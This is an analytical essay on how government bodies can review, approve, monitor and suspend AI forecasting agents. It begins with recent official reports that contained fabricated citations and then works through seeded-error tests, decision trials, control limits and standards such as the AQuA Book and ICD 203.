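Governments have published several documents with false sources since 2025. Deloitte Australia charged the country's employment department A$440,000 (US$290,000) for one such report, according to Newsday (2025). The 237-page report cited academic papers that did not exist and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment (Fortune, 2025). Chris Rudge, a specialist in welfare law, found more than a dozen fabrications attributed to his colleagues, according to Accounting Times. Deloitte refunded part of the fee and corrected the report, but said its findings and recommendations were unaffected.

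The correction made the text more accurate but didn't necessarily improve the advice. If a recommendation stays the same after false evidence is removed, other evidence may support it, or the cited papers may never have influenced it. Readers can't tell which from a corrected reference list.

Deloitte's Canadian firm wrote a 526-page health workforce plan for Newfoundland and Labrador that cost almost C$1.6 million. The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* reports that the plan contained at least four citations that did not exist or appeared not to. One supported an uncontroversial statement that respiratory therapists were under more stress during the pandemic. Another supported the claim that paying staff to stay saves money, which could affect a budget. A supposed co-author of that paper told The Independent that her team had never done such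 an analysis or had the financial data for it. Global News' *Deloitte report for Newfoundland government found to have apparently false citations* reports that Deloitte acknowledged that citations were wrong but stood by the plan.

In Britain, West Midlands Police gave a safety advisory group a report about plans to exclude fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match in Birmingham. The report described an earlier match against West Ham that never took place. One interviewee traced the error to a Microsoft Copilot search, according to *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, an official letter from the chief inspector of constabulary (Cooke, 2026). Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reports that the chief constable had told members of parliament that the force had not used AI, but later admitted that it had.

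The advisory group first decided to exclude the fans on 16 October 2025, after an oral briefing that did not include the errors in the written report. The AI error therefore does not explain that first decision, although some coverage blamed it for the ban. The report came on 24 October, when the group was due to consider the matter afresh. Cooke lists seven other faulty statements in the report, most of which exaggerated the fans' part in earlier disorder in Amsterdam. He concludes that confirmation bias influenced the advice. A check limited to AI-generated claims would not have caught those seven statements.

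In June 2026, the US health department cancelled funding for more than 50 programmes to prevent teenage pregnancy and set new conditions for grants, according to *Court Blocks Trump Admin.'s Abstinence Emphasis in Teen Pregnancy Program* (Langreo, 2026). Grant recipients sued. The judge found that, of seven studies the department had cited, two appeared to be invented and three were not in the journals named (HealthDay, 2026). The New Republic's *Judge Tells RFK Jr. to Stop Using Fake AI Studies* quotes him calling such citations "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", but that does not prove how the department produced them.

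*Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) halted the new policy on 19 August while the case continues. It did not restore the cancelled grants, which Cooper thought another court would probably have to deal with. The review therefore came in time to stop awards under the new conditions but too late for programmes that had already lost their money. Apart from the citations, the policy was also defective because the department had not justified its insistence on abstinence.

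South Africa withdrew a draft national AI policy in April 2026 because at least six of its 67 sources were false, according to iAfrica's *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations*. A report by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had 26 incorrect footnotes out of 492. *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* (George, 2026) gives the same counts for both.

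| Document | Known review before release | Who found the errors | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian report | None reported | An outside academic | After publication |
| Newfoundland and Labrador plan | None reported | Journalists, with help from supposed authors | Six months after publication |
| West Midlands Police report | Senior officers approved it, but some material bypassed the force's intelligence checks | Journalists and then inspectors | After the match |
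| US grant policy | None reported | A court, after a lawsuit | After the old grants ended, before new awards |
| South African draft policy | Quality assurance that failed to verify the citations | Journalists and a civil rights group | After publication, before adoption |
| ENISA report | None reported | University researchers | After publication |

A small sample would probably have exposed some of these errors. A random check of 20 of South Africa's 67 sources would have had an 89% chance of including at least one of the six false ones. Checking 60 of ENISA's 492 footnotes would have had about a 97% chance of finding an error. These organisations lacked someone to open the sources before publication, which takes hours rather than special skill.

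These cases don't show how often review fails, because errors that an organisation catches early rarely become public. Suppose an office corrects 95 of 100 serious errors in its drafts, and journalists find the other five. The public sees only the five that the review missed. If nobody outside looks for those five, the office appears to make no serious errors. The clerk's discovery in Louisiana became public only because the corrected brief was also wrong. The ministry should therefore keep a private log of errors caught before release, recording the stage at which each was caught and what happened next.

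### Planting known errors

A log cannot count errors that nobody found. In a seeded-error test, somebody places known errors in a document and counts the share that reviewers find. Suppose the ministry plants 40 errors in ten old steel briefs, four in each, and reviewers find 26:

Detection rate = 26/40 = 65%

The 95% interval is about 50% to 78%, so the review could be catching half of all errors or three-quarters of them. Narrowing the margin to ten percentage points either way would take about 90 errors. Results within a brief are also correlated, because a tired reviewer may miss every error in it. If that correlation is 0.2, the 40 errors are equivalent to 25 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 45% to 81%.

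The average can hide the results that matter most:

| Type of error | Planted | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | 10 | 9 |
| Figure that differs from the source | 10 | 8 |
| Outdated source | 10 | 6 |
| Missing assumption that would change the recommendation | 10 | 3 |
| All | 40 | 26 |

The reviewers were good at checking references but caught only three of the ten missing assumptions, the errors that could change a decision. With only ten cases, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate runs from about 11% to 60%. If missing assumptions matter most to the ministry, it should test reviewers on more of them rather than on more invented sources.

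**Setting up the test.** The planted errors should resemble those the agent makes. The best source is the ministry's own log, because invented errors tend to be too obvious. Reviewers should work under their normal deadlines and not know how many errors there are, or whether a given brief contains any. Some briefs should have no planted errors so that the tester can count false alarms, since a reviewer who marks every sentence as doubtful will find all 40 errors without distinguishing them from correct statements. As in the trial with false articles, a named person should control the altered briefs.

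The detection rate also allows a rough estimate of how many errors will reach officials. Suppose unchecked briefs contain two errors on average and review catches 65% of them, so that an average of 0.7 per brief remain. If errors are scattered at random, the chance that a brief has none left is e^(−0.7), or about 50%, so about half of the reviewed briefs would still contain at least one error.

A second reviewer would raise detection from 65% to 88% if the two missed errors independently (1 − 0.35²). They will probably miss some of the same errors, because some are hard for everyone to find. The ministry can measure the benefit by having two people, or a person and an AI critic, review the same briefs separately. If they find 30 of the 40 errors between them, the second reviewer has raised detection to 75%.

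The test should continue after the reviewers finish. Suppose they pass their 26 findings to the person responsible for the briefs, who acts on 20 of them, and 16 of the corrections are right. The other four introduce a new error or leave the old one in different words, as happened to the Louisiana lawyer. Only 16 of the 40 planted errors, or 40%, are properly corrected in the final versions. If the ministry reported only that reviewers found 65% of the errors, it would miss the failures that come after detection.

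### A trial that measures decisions

More accurate forecasts can still lead to mixed results. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* describes a study of a bakery business in which AI support improved sales forecasts and reduced waste, but total sales fell. A researcher who measured only accuracy would have missed the drop in sales. The business gained only if it saved more money on waste than it lost in profit from the lower sales.

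Suppose preparing exporters for a tariff rise costs the ministry €1 million and prevents a loss of €5 million if the rise happens. Preparing is worthwhile once the chance of a rise exceeds €1 million divided by €5 million, which gives the ministry's 20% threshold. If the true chance is 25% but the agent forecasts 15%, the ministry does nothing and has an expected loss of €1.25 million. If a review corrected the forecast, the ministry would spend €1 million on preparing instead, so the review would save an expected €250,000, minus its own cost.

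One ministry could not practically measure that benefit from real outcomes. Each unprepared decision costs either nothing or €5 million, so chance variation is much larger than the average difference of €250,000. Even if the review corrected the decision every time, a trial would need about 590 such decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit.

For a more realistic test, a ministry can run a simulated trial using past trade disputes with the countries disguised. It prepares three versions of each brief: a correct one, one with an error that could change the decision, and the flawed version after reviewers have checked it. It randomly assigns officials to versions and asks each whether to prepare exporters for a tariff rise. A decision counts as wrong if it differs from the one most officials make after reading the correct brief, so the ministry can score decisions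 without waiting to see whether tariffs rise.

If officials make the wrong decision 50% of the time with the unreviewed error and 30% of the time after review, the trial needs about 90 decisions in each of those two groups. It needs more if the same officials judge several disputes, because each official's answers will be related. Such a difference would be direct evidence that review improves decisions, though officials may read a brief more carefully in a trial than on a busy day.

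The ministry can also learn from real briefs with little extra work. It could randomly select half of its routine briefs for an extra review and ask the responsible official to record an intended decision before seeing the findings. If officials then change 2 of 50 decisions, the review rarely affects what the ministry does. If they change 15, they are acting on the findings, and a panel that doesn't know which decision came first can judge whether the new decisions are better.

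## Approving the agent for use and watching it afterwards

The ministry now has test results for the agent and for the people who review its briefs. It still has to decide which questions officials may use the agent for, and that depends on how much harm a wrong forecast would do.

### Setting limits from the decision

Suppose the ministry can insure an export contract against a tariff rise for €12,000, and an uninsured contract loses €100,000 if the tariff rises. Insurance is worthwhile when the chance of a rise exceeds 12%. As with the exporter scheme, this threshold is the cost of acting divided by the loss it prevents.

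In the ministry's test, events that the agent put at 10% happened 15% of the time. An official who follows a 10% forecast does not insure, and the average loss is €15,000 per contract. Insurance would have cost €12,000, so following the forecast costs an extra €3,000 per contract, or €240,000 over the 80 forecasts at that level. Events that the agent put at 90% happened only 70% of the time. The 90% forecasts contribute six times as much to the agent's calibration error as the 10% forecasts do, but their error costs nothing here because the official should insure at either 70% or 90%.

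The picture changes with the price of acting. This table assumes that the ministry faces the same choice on all 200 test questions and that acting always prevents the whole €100,000 loss:

| Total cost in thousands of euros | Acting costs 12 | Acting costs 20 | Acting costs 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 2,400 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Never act | 6,800 | 6,800 | 6,800 |
| Follow the agent | 2,640 | 3,600 | 7,100 |

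The agent's Brier score is 0.194 in all three columns, but the ministry gains from following it only when acting costs 20, which gives the same 20% threshold as the exporter scheme. When acting costs 80, the agent's overconfidence in its 90% forecasts leads the ministry to act 30 times when it should not. Recalibration would not make the agent useful for the insurance decision, because it would raise the 10% forecasts to 16% and officials would then insure every contract, which they could do without an agent.

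A sensible rule is to approve the agent only if following it costs less than both always acting and never acting, by enough to pay for the agent and its checks. For the exporter scheme, the estimated saving is €400,000. But when the agent forecasts 10%, the true rate could be anywhere from 9%, which would mean a saving of about €880,000, to 24%, which would mean a loss of about €320,000. This range supports a limited trial with a set review date rather than full approval.

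British government analysts are supposed to agree on acceptable accuracy and margins of error with the person commissioning the work before it begins, according to *The AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, 2025), the official guidance on checking analysis. Xu and colleagues point to M6, a forecasting competition that showed that predicting well is different from making profitable decisions.

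### The approval file

An agent will answer almost any question, so the approval has to name the uses it covers. For the steel agent, the file might look like this:

| Entry | What the ministry records |
|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Yes/no questions about tariffs and anti-dumping duties up to a year ahead, as one input to a brief |
| Excluded uses | Effects of the ministry's own policies, longer horizons, and any decision that rests on the forecast alone |
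| Results by question type | Of events put at 90%, 14 of 15 duty renewals happened but only 7 of 15 sudden policy changes |
| Known failures | One false article moves forecasts 13 points further than a genuine one |
| Version | The product, the underlying model and the date of the test |
| Sources and prompts | The search provider, the saved instructions, the number of runs averaged and any correction formula |
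| Reviewers | Who tested the agent, who checked the tests, and the share of planted errors that brief reviewers catch |
| Overruling | Who may replace the agent's figure, in writing and before the outcome is known |
| Expiry | Twelve months from approval, or earlier if the supplier changes the model |

The Government Analysis Function calls this kind of expiry date a "sunset date". It also separates four roles. A commissioner requests the analysis, an analyst produces it, an assurer checks it, and an approver confirms that the checking was adequate. One person may hold several of these roles, but cannot be both analyst and assurer. When a ministry buys an agent, the supplier does much of the analyst's work, so the supplier's tests cannot serve as the independent check.

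A reviewer needs influence as well as independence. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), written mainly for large American banks, describes "effective challenge" as requiring expertise, independence and enough standing to bring about changes. A junior official who can criticise a brief but not delay it lacks that standing.

Officials should also keep a record when they overrule the agent. If the trade desk raises a forecast from 14% to 30% after a conversation with a diplomat, the log should contain both figures and the reason. After a few dozen such changes, the ministry can score the two sets of forecasts and see whether its officials improve on the agent. People remain responsible for the analysis whether or not they overrule the agent. Under the UK government's *Government Functional Standard GovS 010 Analysis*, each organisation's accounting officer,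 the senior official who answers for its spending, is ultimately accountable for its analysis.

The file can also set conditions on how the agent presents a forecast. De Neufville argues that decision makers struggle to use the probability of a single outcome alone, because they also need to know why it is likely and what would change it. The ministry could require every forecast to include its main reasons and two or three events that would raise or lower the probability.

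### Scoring the agent in use

The ministry should continue the log it kept during testing, and also record which forecasts reached a brief and what officials then decided. Scoring each question as soon as it resolves distorts the results, because "yes" answers can arrive early but "no" answers have to wait for the deadline. Suppose the agent gives each of 50 tariffs a 20% chance of rising within a year. This is exactly right, because ten of them rise, at different times during the year. After six months, five questions have resolved, all "yes", and their average Brier score is a poor 0.64. By the end of the year, the average for all 50 is 0.16. The ministry should therefore group questions by deadline and score each group only when all its deadlines have passed.

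A control limit separates ordinary variation from a change that needs investigation. In the ministry's test, the standard deviation of the Brier score from question to question was 0.26. If 40 questions reach their deadlines each quarter, a common choice of limit is:

0.194 + 2 × 0.26/√40 = 0.28

An unchanged agent would exceed this limit by chance in roughly 2% of quarters. But a real decline could take several quarters to detect, because an agent whose true average had worsened to 0.25 would exceed the limit in only about 26% of quarters. Pooling the last four quarters lowers the limit to 0.235 and raises the chance of detecting this decline to about 77%, but means waiting a year. A batch of hard questions can also push the score up, so the reviewer should check whether the base-rate forecast also did worse on the same questions.

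Because outcomes arrive slowly, the ministry also needs a check that doesn't depend on them. Every week it can rerun 40 fixed questions on the same saved pages, average five runs of each, and compare the results with the original answers. Given the run-to-run variation described earlier, about two of the 40 answers should move by more than five percentage points by chance. If 14 move that far, the supplier has probably changed something.

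When the supplier announces a new model, the ministry should run the fixed questions on the old and new versions. If the search system changes, both versions should also answer live questions on the same day, because saved pages can't test search. The old version's accuracy record and its results with false articles don't apply to the new version. The purchase contract should therefore require notice of changes and, if possible, a few months in which both versions remain available.

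### Faults that bot builders report

Bots in Metaculus tournaments lose many points to simple errors. One leading bot lost 80 points on a single question because of a units error, and about 150 by missing ten questions. In the autumn 2025 tournament, the best five bots beat the plain models they were built on by only 5 to 11 points per question, so one 80-point error could cancel the gain from about ten questions. Some builders of other bots found that their bots treated open questions as settled and gave near-certain answers.

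A trade ministry can catch most of these faults with simple rules:

| Fault | How it might appear | Check before the forecast reaches a brief |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit | The agent reads thousands of tonnes as tonnes | Hold any number more than ten times above or below the last known value |
| Missed question | A run fails overnight and nobody notices | Count expected and recorded forecasts every day |
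| Open question read as settled | The agent takes a proposed duty for one in force and answers 99% | Above 97% or below 3%, have a person open the official notice |
| Unreadable page | The customs website loads its tariff table with JavaScript | List pages that failed to load, and have a person read the official ones |

The last fault comes from de Neufville, who names JavaScript as a particular obstacle.

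Some faults will get past these rules. About two-thirds of the prize winners in the autumn 2025 tournament reviewed their bots' logs and misses by hand, and several builders found errors in units and dates that way. Each quarter, a reviewer at the ministry could read the ten forecasts with the worst scores and decide whether each miss was due to bad luck, missing evidence, misread evidence or a program fault. The set should also include ten forecasts that scored well, and the reviewer should not know which are which. Hiding the scores keeps hindsight from making every miss look like a mistake, and including good forecasts lets the reviewer find those that were right for a bad reason.

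### When to suspend the agent

The ministry should write its rules for suspending the agent before it needs them, because officials who have come to rely on the agent will find reasons to keep using it.

| What happens | What the ministry does |
|---|---|
| One quarter's score exceeds the limit | Keeps using the agent, but a specialist checks each forecast while a reviewer looks for the cause |
| Two quarters in a row exceed it | Suspends the agent for the question types that got worse |
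| The supplier changes the model or search without notice | Suspends the agent until it has passed the tests again |
| A fault reaches a decision | Suspends the agent at once and rechecks every brief written since the fault began |
| Part of the log is missing | Suspends the agent until logging works |

One named person, outside the team that uses the briefs, should have the power to suspend the agent without asking that team. Officials also need something to use while the agent is suspended, such as base rates and estimates from the ministry's own specialists. If those specialists have stopped making forecasts, the agent will be very hard to suspend.

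### Forecasts that change what they predict

Preparing exporters does not affect whether the partner raises its duty, but negotiating with the partner might. Suppose the ministry negotiates whenever the forecast is above 20%, and that negotiation cuts the chance of a rise from 40% to 10%. A forecast of 40% then leads to negotiation and a 10% chance, while a forecast of 10% leaves the chance at 40%. No forecast can match the chance that results from it, and a warning that prevents a tariff rise will usually get a bad score.

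The ministry can avoid this problem by asking for the chance of a rise if it does not negotiate, and recording whether it did. A conditional forecast can be checked only when its condition is met, and the ministry always negotiates after a high forecast. It therefore has to judge high forecasts from similar disputes in which it took no part.

A published forecast can also make itself come true. Exporters who read that a duty is likely may rush their shipments, and the surge of imports then gives the partner's steelmakers a reason to demand protection. Say the chance of a rise is 20% if nobody publishes a forecast, and every ten points in a published forecast add five:

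0.20 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.40

A published forecast of 40% would then be perfectly calibrated, and no accuracy score could show that half of the risk came from publishing it. The Government Analysis Function allows departments to leave a model off their public lists if people might change their behaviour once they knew about it. A ministry could apply the same test when deciding whether to publish a forecast. Xu and colleagues list feedback between forecasts and outcomes among the problems that still need methods.

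### Many offices relying on one model

Agreement between forecasts is much weaker evidence when the agents that produced them are built on the same language model. Suppose the trade ministry, the finance ministry, the central bank and the steel industry's association all use such agents, and all forecast a 10% chance of a tariff rise. If each agent misses 20% of tariff rises and their errors are independent, all four will miss the same rise only 0.16% of the time (0.2⁴). If half of each agent's misses come from a cause that affects all four at once, such as a gap in a shared news archive, they will all miss together at least 10% of the time, more than 60 times as often.

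The Federal Reserve asks banks to assess this kind of aggregate risk, which arises when several models share assumptions, data or methods. Assessing it requires a list of what everyone uses. British departments should publish a list of their business-critical models at least once a year, and the Ministry of Defence regularly updates its own. For forecasting agents, the list should include the product's name, the underlying model and the search provider, because two products with different names may share the same model and provider. It should also show which offices would lose their forecasts if one supplier failed.

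### What official standards require

None of the four best-known standards was written mainly for forecasting agents, and their legal force differs widely.

| Standard | Status | Most useful part | Main gap for forecasting agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA Book | Guidance for British government analysis, with some mandatory rules | Separate checker, stated limits of use, expiry date | No method for scoring probabilities |
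| Intelligence Community Directive 203 | Binding on US intelligence agencies | Rules on sources, uncertainty, assumptions and alternatives | Relies on an analyst who can explain the work |
| NIST framework | Voluntary and under revision | A common structure for managing AI risks | Covers AI in general |
| US guidance on banks' models | Not enforceable | Comparison with outcomes, monitoring, list of models | Excludes generative and agentic AI |

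Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the office that oversees American intelligence agencies (ODNI), defines "very unlikely" as 5% to 20% and "unlikely" as 20% to 45%. Forecasts of 6% and 19% are therefore both "very unlikely", but they call for opposite actions at the 12% threshold for insurance, so a brief should also give the number. The directive forbids putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. It also requires analysts to explain how a major judgement has changed since the last product, which would expose the unexplained move from 22% to 14% in the ministry's first brief.

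AI makes compliance with the directive harder to verify. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes a report produced without human involvement. SC Media's *Finished intelligence without the tradecraft* warns that a generated assessment can have the right structure and confidence language even when nobody can trace its sentences to sources. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It*, CIA analysts are still working out how to validate and cite AI-generated material. A ministry that borrows the directive's rules should check the saved pages and notes behind a brief as well as its wording.

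NIST, the American standards institute, published its *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023 and is now revising it. The framework's four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. Mondaq's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* describes a voluntary version for finance that adds 230 controls. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026) reports that banking and software associations urged the US government in February 2026 to keep the core structure of NIST's framework. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST also plans to study how logging and monitoring should change for AI incidents, including harm from incorrect outputs.

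In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance for banks. A footnote in the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, but banks must still decide on suitable controls for such tools themselves. The regulators plan to ask for information on these models, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance*. A supplier who advertises a forecasting agent as "SR 11-7 compliant" is citing a document that no longer applies.

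Many of the requirements suit only one kind of output:

| Requirement | For a probability | For a scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Compare outputs with outcomes | Yes, over many forecasts | No, unless it contains a dated event with a probability |
| Set performance limits | Yes | No |
| Get similar results from repeated runs | Yes, within a measured spread | No, because a good set needs variety |
| State key assumptions and what follows if they fail | Useful | Essential |
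| Consider alternatives and name indicators to watch | Useful | Essential |
| Describe sources, use an independent checker, set an expiry date | Yes | Yes |

The bank guidance defines a model as a method that produces quantitative estimates, so a written scenario would fall outside it even without the footnote. Directive 203 fits scenarios better, because its rule on alternatives includes imagining possible futures. A scenario has no score to check against a control limit, but the ministry can set the scenario to expire when a particular event happens. If the partner signs an agreement exempting the ministry's exporters from steel duties, officials should withdraw the scenarios that assume no exemption and ask for new ones.
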